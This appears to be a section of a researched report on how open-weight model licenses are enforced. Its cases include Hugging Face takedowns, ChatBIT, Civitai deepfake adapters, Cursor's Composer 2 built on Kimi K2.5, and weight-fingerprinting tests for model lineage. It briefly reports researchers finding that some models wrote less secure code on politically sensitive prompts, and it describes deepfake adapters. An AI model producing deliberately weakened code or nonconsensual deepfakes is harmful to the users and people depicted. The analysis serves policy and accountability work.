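A developer that claims copyright can go beyond an ordinary complaint and send a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. Websites normally remove material when they receive a valid notice, though the uploader can object with a counter-notice. A developer could therefore get a derivative taken down without first proving that weights have copyright. A knowingly false claim can lead to liability, but a developer can honestly believe it owns a copyright while the copyright status of weights remains unsettled. In the thread *DMCA takedown notice*, Hugging Face staff member no-mad explained the procedure to an uploader whose files the company had to block.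 Meta sent Hugging Face a notice about the first LLaMA model in March 2023, and a user in another thread, *Legal issue(s)*, mentioned that Meta had claimed copyright in the weights.

### Xi Jinping's singing voice

The program so-vits-svc converts one person's singing into another person's voice. Section 4 of its license prohibits using the project for illegal, religious or political activities. Hugging Face removed a voice model of Xi Jinping in August 2022 and two more repositories in 2023, `XiJinPing_Singing` and `WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4`. (Winnie-the-Pooh is a common way of mocking Xi.)

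Hugging Face staff publicly cited section 4 when they removed `XiJinPing_Singing`. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a Hugging Face cofounder also justified one removal by saying that the company's own terms ban impersonating people without their consent.

These removals are the closest known parallel to what A's developer might want in the invented chain from A to D. Hugging Face applied a restriction from further up the supply chain to a model that someone else had made and published. Since June 2023, its content policy has let it restrict anything that violates "an applicable License", and it can enforce that policy against anyone who uses its site. It didn't have to show that the uploader had agreed to the restriction or that anyone owned a copyright, so a hub can act on a restriction that might fail in court.

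It can also act selectively. 404 Media found that Hugging Face still hosted similar models of Joe Biden, although a ban on political activities should cover both leaders. The removals became public a few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site.

It is also unclear who wanted the models removed. Hugging Face initially redacted the August 2023 request. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more of the request and said it came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not determine whether Chinese officials had pressured anyone. They found no published request for the Winnie-the-Pooh repository, though the list now attributes one to so-vits-svc. The file for the 2022 request in Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* also contains little information, since it is only 83 bytes long, about the length of a short sentence.

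GitHub handled a similar demand differently in 2021. Chinese authorities asked it to remove software that imitated Xi's voice, saying the software broke Chinese law. Gorwa and Veale could still open many of the repositories from Europe.

Their larger worry is that Hugging Face has no fixed list of licenses it will enforce, and some licenses contain conditions that are vague or tied to one country's laws. The license for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, forbids using it to harm "living beings in any way". The license for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, forbids users from breaking Chinese law. If Hugging Face enforced the Baichuan 2 term consistently, it might have to remove derivatives that are legal everywhere except China.

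### ChatBIT and Llama's ban on military use

A hub can remove only the models it hosts. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), describes ChatBIT, a model presented in an academic paper. Six researchers, some from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, built it by fine-tuning a Llama model to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Their paper didn't say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

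Llama's acceptable-use policy bans military uses and espionage. Meta's director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta is not known to have taken any further step. It could have declared the license terminated, but the researchers would still have had the weights. A lawsuit in California against Chinese military institutes would have raised questions of state immunity, and a judgment would have been almost impossible to collect. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also describes Llama's military ban as hard to enforce (RSIS, 2025).

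Even the applicable license is uncertain, because Pomfret and Pang identify the base model as Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Meta released Llama 2 that July under a different license.

A Meta executive played down the threat from ChatBIT because its makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, while other models are trained on trillions of tokens (pieces of text). The comparison is misleading because a fine-tuned model keeps what its parent learned and needs far less data than a model trained from scratch.

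ChatBIT's base model is known because its makers named it. Pomfret and Pang found two other papers that named Llama, one on electronic warfare and one on policing. If a military laboratory had kept its work secret, Meta would not have known there was anything to object to.

### Deepfake adapters on Civitai

Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models, hosted many adapters for imitating particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. At least 80% were LoRA adapters, which take about 15 minutes to train with 20 photos and a high-end consumer graphics card. In a closer look at 2,083 deepfake models derived from Stable Diffusion and Flux, the paper found that 96% imitated women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram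 followers.

These figures measure availability and don't show how many people made sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", but tags are a poor guide to what uploaders intended. Civitai banned sexual images of real people without banning models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason to keep their descriptions and sample images innocuous.

Civitai also let users pay others to make models and images. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and found 323 for deepfakes of real people. In 24 of the 323 requests, at least one sample image had one of Civitai's adult-content ratings (R or higher).

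The base models' licenses offered little help, because an uploader can publish an adapter without personally breaking a ban on harassment such as the one in CompVis's license for Stable Diffusion. The harassment happens later, often on the private computer of someone who downloaded the adapter. The base model's developer can see the adapter but not what people make with it.

In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would delete every model and image depicting a real person, even innocuous ones. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) describes the change as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cites the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act, but doesn't mention a model license.

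Payment companies were probably the more immediate cause. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai had already banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from them. The Take It Down Act punishes people who post nonconsensual intimate images and requires platforms to have a procedure for removing reported ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act doesn't require a website to delete an adapter that makes ordinary portraits.

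404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, a count by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. Users reposted more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". People found particular models by entering the old name, old address or SHA-256 hash (a code computed from a file's contents) on a separate website. The people who reposted the models kept a better record of where they came from than the models' Hugging Face pages provided. A moderator with a list of the deleted models' hashes could also find exact copies, but changing a single weight would change the hash.

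Hugging Face's rules were open to interpretation. Hawkins and colleagues read an earlier version as forbidding models of people who hadn't consented, whereas 404 Media found no explicit ban on imitating real people. The policy did clearly prohibit sexual content made without consent. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed some of these models in July 2025, after Transformer sent it links to them. The company left others up and did not ban the most active uploaders.

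### A use policy that reached 563 derivatives

Stability AI had more success with a use restriction that same month. The company changed its use policy to prohibit sexually explicit content, effective July 31, 2025. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) also covers people who run the weights on their own computers.

Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that 563 adapters, merges and other derivatives would no longer work in the site's image generator. Civitai also said it would remove explicit images made with the affected models, of which there were fewer than 6,000. It described these steps as necessary to remain compliant, and there is no sign that Stability AI sued. Civitai would have been easy to pursue because it was an identifiable company running the models on a public website.

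But the effect was limited. Users could still download all 563 derivatives, and Civitai said people had rarely used them in its generator. The new policy didn't apply to Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, which were much more popular. This is probably because the RAILs for those older models contain their own lists of forbidden uses, which a later change to a separate policy can't extend.

Civitai also needed to know which models descended from Stability AI's. It presumably relied on the base model each uploader had entered. If so, any derivative with a wrong entry would have stayed in the generator.

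### Why nobody can calculate an enforcement rate

The enforcement rate, the share of violations that led to some action, cannot be calculated because both the number that led to action and the total are unknown.

There have certainly been more enforcement actions than the table suggests. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) says that Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image models, sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models and may ban users. It gives no totals. Other companies may do the same without announcing it, and they have little reason to publicize private settlements.

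The number of violations is even harder to establish because people can run open-weight models in private. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) observed some attempted misuse by putting image-editing demos on Hugging Face that recorded users' requests but returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Roughly 650 requests, or 83% of the sexual ones, sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture, although nobody had advertised the demos for this purpose.

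But these requests can't be counted as license violations. The demos produced no images, Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people, and whether such a use breaks a license depends on the model. It is also unclear what counts as one violation. If 1,000 people download one deepfake adapter and make 10,000 abusive images with it, the number of violations could be one, 1,000 or 10,000.

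Apparent misuse is common and known enforcement of licenses is rare, though the available evidence supports only a loose comparison between the two. New laws may make some of the licenses' restrictions less important. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems designed to make nonconsensual intimate images. The ban was due to take effect on December 2, 2026, subject to formal adoption by the Council of the EU.

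### Whether to track use or drop the restrictions

In May 2025, McDuff and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAILs and similar licenses accounted for 12.1% and open-source licenses for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all models had a license, so roughly 79,000 models had a RAIL-type license. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, and the number of such models may well have grown, but the 12.1% share is half the 24.0% that the group reported for January 2024. The two counts may have grouped licenses differently.

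McDuff and colleagues argue that developers urgently need tools for checking whether users obey licenses with use restrictions. A code scanner can find a program that loads a restricted model, but it may not show how people use the program. They suggest public forums for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks hidden in its output. They are particularly concerned about academics and small organizations, which can't afford to monitor their models. They expect that without better tools, people will become cynical about the licenses and violate them more often.

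These tools would solve only part of the problem. A fingerprint might show that model D descends from A, but not that someone is using D to harass a neighbor. A watermark could link an abusive image to a model, but an investigator would have to find the person who made it. Software that reported each use to the developer would reveal more, but it would take away the privacy that leads many people to run a model themselves.

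Supporters of open source believe people should be free to run software for any purpose, so they object to use restrictions no matter how well violations can be tracked. A practical objection is that restrictions burden people who read and follow licenses but did not stop ChatBIT's makers. The Xi Jinping removals also show that a vague clause can be used to justify suppressing political satire.

Restrictions may set norms even when nobody enforces them. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face has promoted the OpenRAIL licenses partly to spread norms among developers. Users of gated models at least have an opportunity to read the terms. McDuff and colleagues also see a consensus forming about which restrictions models need, because many licenses word them similarly.

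Similar wording is weak evidence of a norm among users, because the people who write licenses often copy from one another. The behavior of companies and developers is better evidence. Civitai followed Stability AI's new policy without any known lawsuit, and when Wang and colleagues told developers about missing model terms, some of them corrected their licenses. But Civitai and these developers were identifiable and knew about the terms. A norm can't influence the user of D, who has never seen A's restrictions. On this evidence, use restrictions have some effect on companies with a business or reputation to protect, and very little on anonymous users or foreign armies.

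## Cursor's Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

Nearly all the derivatives discussed so far are files that other people can download, usually from a hub page with at least a few fields filled in. A company can also alter an open-weight model, keep the result on servers it controls and sell access to it. Its customers never see the weights, and they learn the model's lineage only if the company discloses it or lets it slip. In March 2026 Cursor, the company behind a popular AI tool for programmers, let the lineage of its Composer 2 model slip and then disclosed it.

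### A name in the network traffic

On March 19, the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a new model for its tool Cursor. In a later letter to the company, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) quote Anysphere's description of the model as "continued pre-training of a base model combined with reinforcement learning". In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing model on a large amount of additional text, in this case mostly code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Anysphere therefore acknowledged from the start that Composer 2 was built on an existing model, but didn't name it.

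A developer known as Fynn identified the parent within hours. As VentureBeat describes it, Fynn set up a proxy server, a program that relays network traffic, and sent Cursor's requests through it. One of them contained this identifier:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released in January. The "p" replaces the decimal point, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. The next two parts could be the date March 17 and a training step, though that is a guess.

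Moonshot employees reportedly pointed to a matching tokenizer as a second clue. A tokenizer splits text into the units a model processes, and model families usually have different lists of units. An outsider can infer something about the list by sending text to a service and checking how many units it counts. Developers who continue training a model normally keep its tokenizer, because the model's input and output weights depend on the list.

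Neither clue was conclusive. Anysphere could have given any model that identifier, and a company can train a model from scratch using someone else's published tokenizer. But Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours. Cofounder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

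Cursor then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. The company had compared candidates on their coding knowledge, their ability to track a program's state, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post introducing the paper. The two documents give more information about Composer 2's base model and training than most model cards on Hugging Face give about the models they describe.

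### The sentence Moonshot added to the MIT License

Moonshot releases its Kimi models under what it calls a modified MIT license. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Modified MIT License* is a copy of the version for Kimi K2, an earlier model. It adds one sentence to the standard MIT text. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user quoted the same sentence from the K2.5 license and asked why Cursor hadn't followed it.

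The sentence applies to commercial products that use "the Software (or any derivative works thereof)" and have "more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than 20 million US dollars" in monthly revenue. The company behind such a product must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface".

Cursor was probably far below the first threshold, since the House committees put its daily users at more than one million. But the newsletter Natural 20 gave its reported revenue as $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the second threshold. Unless Anysphere had negotiated other terms, it had to display the name.

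The extra sentence matters most for online services. The ordinary MIT License requires a copyright notice in copies of the work, and Cursor's customers don't receive a copy of Composer 2. If Moonshot had used the standard license, Anysphere could have left Kimi undisclosed without violating it. The same is true of a service built on one of the many Qwen models under Apache-2.0, whose notice requirements also apply to distributed copies.

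Sanger apologized for not naming Kimi in the launch post, but the license requires the name to appear in the product itself.

### Permission through Fireworks

Cursor said it complied with the license through its arrangement with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for other businesses. Posting from its Kimi account on X, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership, and said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation for Composer 2.

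It isn't obvious why going through Fireworks would satisfy the license. Moonshot's sentence applies to anyone who uses the model or a derivative in a large commercial product, no matter whose servers run it. According to the technical report, Cursor's own machines trained the model and sent updated weights to Fireworks after every step of reinforcement learning, so that Fireworks could run the model's next attempts at coding tasks. Cursor must therefore have had the full weights, rather than merely sending requests to a copy that Fireworks held.

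The explanation works if Moonshot had agreed, directly or through Fireworks, to terms that replaced the display requirement. The word "authorized" suggests it had, but the agreement isn't public, and the reported statement doesn't mention the display requirement. VentureBeat concluded that the use was commercially licensed but that Cursor may not have met the license's attribution requirement. Both could be true if the partnership allowed the use without waiving that requirement.

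Any breach now seems unlikely to have consequences, because Moonshot would have trouble suing over a use it had publicly called authorized. The case also shows the risk of measuring license violations from public evidence alone. A researcher who compared the public license with Cursor's interface would have counted a violation, even though both companies considered the use authorized.

### What a quarter of the compute means

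Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had. Cursor has not shown how it calculated the share, and it would have needed an estimate of Moonshot's compute.

Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, the next version. Both versions started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, a saved set of weights. If Cursor counted the same way both times, its training compute rose from 3 times Moonshot's to about 5.7 times (85/15), and Kimi's share fell from 25% to 15% only because the total grew.

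The share of compute makes little difference under the license, because Moonshot's sentence doesn't exempt derivatives with a lot of new training. US copyright law defines a derivative work as one "based upon" an earlier work and sets no limit on how much new material it can contain. It is doubtful that a court would accept copyright in weights, but one that did would ask how much of Kimi's protected material remained in Composer 2. Compute doesn't measure that, and much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to running the model on practice tasks rather than changing it.

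According to the technical report, Cursor sent Fireworks only the differences between successive versions of the model, which compressed to a few gigabytes per step. The full model has 1.04 trillion weights, or about 1,040 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so each compressed update was well under 1% of its size. This shows that a lot of computation can go into small changes. It doesn't show how far Composer 2 ended up from Kimi K2.5, because hundreds of such updates can add up and they came after the continued pretraining.

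EU rules use compute to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties. This determines who is responsible for the new model, not whether it descends from the old one.

For a safety reviewer, the extra training matters a great deal, because tests of Kimi K2.5 are no longer a good guide to what Composer 2 can do. Cursor ran both models on three sets of programming tasks:

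| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, from Cursor's own engineering work | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |

Moonshot reported higher scores for its own model on the two public tests. Its score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual would leave Composer 2 with almost no gain on that test. The improvement is clearest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.

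New training can also introduce faults that someone who has tested only Kimi K2.5 would not know to look for. During reinforcement learning, Cursor noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor monitored for such behaviors and added rewards to correct them where needed.

The parent model still matters. Training mostly changes how a model behaves on inputs like those in the training data, so a fault that appears only with unusual inputs could survive even when later training uses three quarters of the compute or more. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House committees later cited researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The summary doesn't name Kimi or Composer as one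 of these models. Still, knowing that Composer 2 came from a Chinese model would give a security reviewer a reason to run that test that the product's name alone would not.

Composer 2's lineage may go back further than Kimi. In their letter, the committees cite American AI companies' accusation that Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models. The letter doesn't establish that Moonshot used such data for K2.5. If Moonshot did, Composer 2 was also shaped indirectly by American models, and Cursor's disclosure of its base model would not reveal that.

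### A model without a page

According to VentureBeat's *Cursor’s new coding model Composer 2 is here*, Composer 2 was available in Cursor, with no sign of a release on outside platforms. It therefore had no `base_model` field, and a study of Hugging Face metadata would miss it. Outsiders also had no weights to compare with Kimi's.

Fynn's discovery depended on two oversights. Cursor had used a descriptive name internally, and its software let a user intercept that name. According to Fynn, Composer 1.5 had blocked such interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2. If the identifier had been `composer-2-fast`, the same experiment would have revealed nothing about Kimi. Fynn's advice was "At least rename the model ID," which a company that wanted to hide a model's origin could easily do.

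No one can say how many other services have an undisclosed open-weight parent, because cases have become known only when the maker disclosed the parent or made a mistake. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor's valuation rested partly on its reputation for original research, and that a Chinese base model was awkward for its business and government customers.

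Cursor has since been more open about its base model. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) dates the release of Composer 2.5 to May 18, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Kimi K2.5 as its starting point. But Cursor's model menu lists it as `cursor-composer-2-5`, so a programmer who never visits the product page may still not see Kimi's name. Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. That model would have no parent, but if Cursor offers it only as a service, outsiders will again have to rely on the company's account of its origin.

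### The House chairs' report

The committees' Republican chairs opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb. They asked Anysphere for its discussions of whether and when to disclose Composer 2's origin, its communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing, and any checks for hidden flaws in the Chinese models it used. They added the delivery company DoorDash to the investigation in July.

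In the resulting report, published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosure of its origin. They compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove, and argue that derivatives would be much harder to locate. Composer 2 supports their point about renaming. The chairs also want Congress to fund American alternatives and bar Chinese models from federal systems, but the difficulty of tracing a model's origin does not show that the model is dangerous.

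Airbnb told the committees that it ran customized Qwen models in the United States. One of them powered an assistant that handled about 80,000 conversations a day, and another summarized about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash reported spending at least $5,000 to run each of 25 Chinese model families. It estimated that it could switch most of them almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

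Both companies told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models. Download counts are also a poor measure, because a company can serve millions of customers after downloading a model once. The committees got their figures by asking the companies, but a private customer has much less power to demand an answer.

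The chairs recommend a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI "bill of materials" that lists the components in a product. Even a one-line entry for Composer 2 naming Kimi K2.5 would have shown customers the base model that Fynn had to find in the network traffic.

Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that the company has made no decision and set no timetable.

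## Testing descent without a record: Llama 3-V, Pangu and later methods

Composer 2's parent became known because Cursor's software sent a descriptive model name over the network. Without such a slip, or an honest entry in the parent field, anyone who suspects that one model descends from another has to compare the two models. In 2024, Chinese developers recognized their own work in the behavior of Llama 3-V, and its makers apologized within days. In 2025, a group of critics compared the weights of a Huawei model with those of an Alibaba model, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

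### Llama 3-V and the bamboo slips

On May 29, 2024, three developers announced Llama 3-V, a model that handles images and text. According to China Daily, two were computer science students at Stanford and the third had graduated from the University of Southern California. Social media users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the two models had very similar code, with some variables renamed, and identical tokenizers, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

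These matches pointed to copied code, but a team can reuse another team's code and still train its own weights. A comparison of weights would also have been hard to interpret because both models, as their names suggest, build on Meta's Llama 3. Many of their weights could be similar even if the two teams had worked independently.

ModelBest had better evidence from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts from China's Warring States period (475–221 BC). Its research team had spent months scanning the slips and labeling the characters by hand, and had never published the data. MiniCPM could read these characters, and on June 2 ModelBest confirmed that Llama 3-V could too. Llama 3-V even made the same mistakes as MiniCPM, according to Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team quoted in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*.

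Shared mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. If each character had ten equally likely misreadings, two independent models that misread the same five characters would agree on all five about once in 100,000 times. Real errors are less random, since models tend to confuse characters that look alike, so independent models would agree more often than this. But a team without the training data would be unlikely to have a model that could read the slips.

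Behavior alone can't distinguish copied weights from a model trained on MiniCPM's answers. But Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that the models' configuration files also matched, and that the team hid Llama 3-V once people raised questions. The two Stanford students apologized and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*.

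### Huawei's Pangu and a weight fingerprint

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE on June 30, 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), arguing that the model derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The paper lists six names but no affiliations, so the accusers were in effect anonymous.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, part of each layer consists of several parallel blocks, called experts, and the model uses only some of them for each token. A developer can "upcycle" an ordinary model into an MoE model by copying the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, to make the experts, and then training further. Upcycling keeps the attention part of each layer, which relates tokens to one another, so the accusers looked for traces of Qwen there.

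Their fingerprint takes four steps.

1. Take the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) from every layer of a model.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of the numbers in each matrix, a measure of how spread out they are.
3. List the results from the first layer to the last. This gives four curves per model, one for each type of matrix.
4. Calculate the correlation between each curve and the matching curve of the other model. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curves to the same length.

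A correlation of 1 means that two curves have exactly the same shape. Yoon and colleagues found correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

The comparison also included models whose parents are known. The attention curves of a Llama 3.1 model that Nvidia had fine-tuned were nearly identical to those of Meta's original, and two community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B also had curves close to their parent's. The most relevant control was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, whose curves still resembled those of the smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had upcycled to make it.

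These controls show that descendants can score high. To support the accusation, unrelated models must also score low, and the test is weakest on this point. Correlation compares the shape of the curves and ignores the size of the numbers. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model and 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09 in another. No value matches, but the correlation is 0.98 because both curves rise. Real models have dozens of layers, but if training tends to produce a similar trend from first layer to last, unrelated models could score high for the same reason.

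The paper's figures support this objection. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues attribute to natural variation among models that share training methods. If shared methods can produce 0.9 without shared weights, 0.927 is not far outside the range. Twelve models also form only 66 pairs, too few to establish how rarely unrelated models reach such a score.

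Yoon and colleagues found that the feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B follow similar curves, while those of two Qwen models differ substantially. But a single contrasting pair is a small control. The tokenizers of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also don't match, unlike those in the Kimi case. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave the mismatched tokens new random weights, which is possible but would itself need explaining.

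Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. The Decoder reports that the lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, not by further training another developer's model. The lab also said it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

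The fingerprint is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove descent. Even proof of descent would not establish the copyright violation that Yoon and colleagues suggest, because Qwen2.5-14B is under Apache-2.0, which allows derivatives that keep the required notices. It would matter more whether Huawei had described the model's origin truthfully.

### What the tester can see

Outsiders could compare Pangu's weights because Huawei had published them. They have less evidence to examine when a company offers a model only as a service.

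| Available to the tester | Example | What they can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of both models | Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B | Weights, probabilities and answers |
| Probabilities for text the tester chooses | A service that returns them | How well each model predicts the same text |
| Generated text only | A typical chat service | Answers, rare knowledge and shared mistakes |
| Configuration files and tags | A scan of a whole hub | Clues to missing license and derivation fields |

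### Tests that need the weights

A more detailed fingerprint compares the matrices themselves instead of reducing each one to a single number. Two equivalent networks can store the same units in a different order, so *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) first solves an assignment problem to find the pairing of units that gives the best overall match. It then compares the pattern of similarities within one matrix with the pattern within the other. The test correctly classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including models that had gone through six kinds of later training or alteration. It took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

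*SeedPrints* addresses models that look alike because their developers used the same recipe. A model's weights start out random, set by a number called the seed. These starting weights give the model slight but repeatable biases in its predictions even before training, and the biases remain statistically detectable throughout training. A fine-tune inherits its parent's seed, whereas two models trained separately on the same data would normally have different seeds. The method could tell seeds apart in Llama-style and Qwen-style models.

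A fingerprint match shows at most that two models are related, not which is the parent or whether both descend from a third. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to reconstruct whole family trees from weights alone.

The method first measures the distance between two models' weights, averaged over the layers. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so parents and children are close together. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models in the tree. For adapters, the method instead uses the rank of the difference between two models. Rank counts the independent patterns of change in a matrix. A LoRA adapter with matrices of width 8, like the one described earlier, can add at most eight such patterns per layer.

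Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't identify the parent. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from outliers:

kurtosis = average of (weight − mean)⁴ / [average of (weight − mean)²]²

Kurtosis is higher when a few weights lie far from the rest. For example, ten weights split evenly between −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1, while eight zeros, a 3 and a −3 have a kurtosis of 5. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises during broad, general training and falls during specialized fine-tuning. If two close models are both specialized, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

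Suppose the distance between models P and Q is 2, between Q and R is 3, and between P and R is 4. The two shortest links connect P to Q and Q to R. If P has the highest kurtosis, P is the parent of Q, and Q is the parent of R. If Q has the highest, it is the parent of both P and R. For larger groups, an algorithm searches for the minimum directed spanning tree, the set of links that gives every model except the root exactly one parent at the lowest total distance. The algorithm penalizes links whose direction contradicts the kurtosis, but it can still choose one if the distances strongly favor it.

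Horwitz and colleagues tested this on more than 500 models, mostly small image models that they had fine-tuned themselves. They counted a link as correct only if it connected the right two models in the right direction.

| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 105 models, adapters of various ranks | 1.00 |
| 105 models, adapters of one rank | 0.96 |
| 105 models, full fine-tunes | 0.94 |
| 105 models, adapters and full fine-tunes mixed | 0.83 |
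| 121 models in one tree with five levels | 0.79 |

Converting half the models to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers reduced performance by less than one percentage point, though the paper doesn't report a test of the 4-bit copies that are common on Hugging Face.

The study's only real-world tree covered five Stable Diffusion versions. The method got every link right except one, making version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. It also required the information that these versions came from general training rather than specialized fine-tuning, because kurtosis changes in opposite directions in the two cases. An investigator who knows nothing about a model's history might choose the wrong type of training and reverse the links.

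Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, combine weights with behavior. Their method tests whether the changes from a suspected parent to a child look like the effects of fine-tuning. For each position in the network, they calculate

difference model's weight = starting weight + parent's weight − child's weight,

where the starting weight is the one from which the parent's own training began. If a weight started at 0.10, was 0.80 in the parent and is 0.82 in the child, the difference model gets 0.08. The result is a third working network, which should contain what fine-tuning altered or erased.

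The test then runs all three models on the same inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. Language models receive 50 prompts from each of six datasets and generate five responses to each prompt. A small network, trained on known parent-child pairs, combines the results for the child and the difference model. If the combination is close enough to the parent's result, the test counts the parent and child as related.

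The test set for language models had 27 derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B and 51 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method recognized 97% of the related Llama pairs and 99% of the related Qwen pairs, and wrongly matched 2% of the unrelated Llama pairs and 1% of the unrelated Qwen pairs. An earlier method recognized about 80% of the related pairs and wrongly matched 33% of the unrelated Llama pairs and 21% of the unrelated Qwen pairs.

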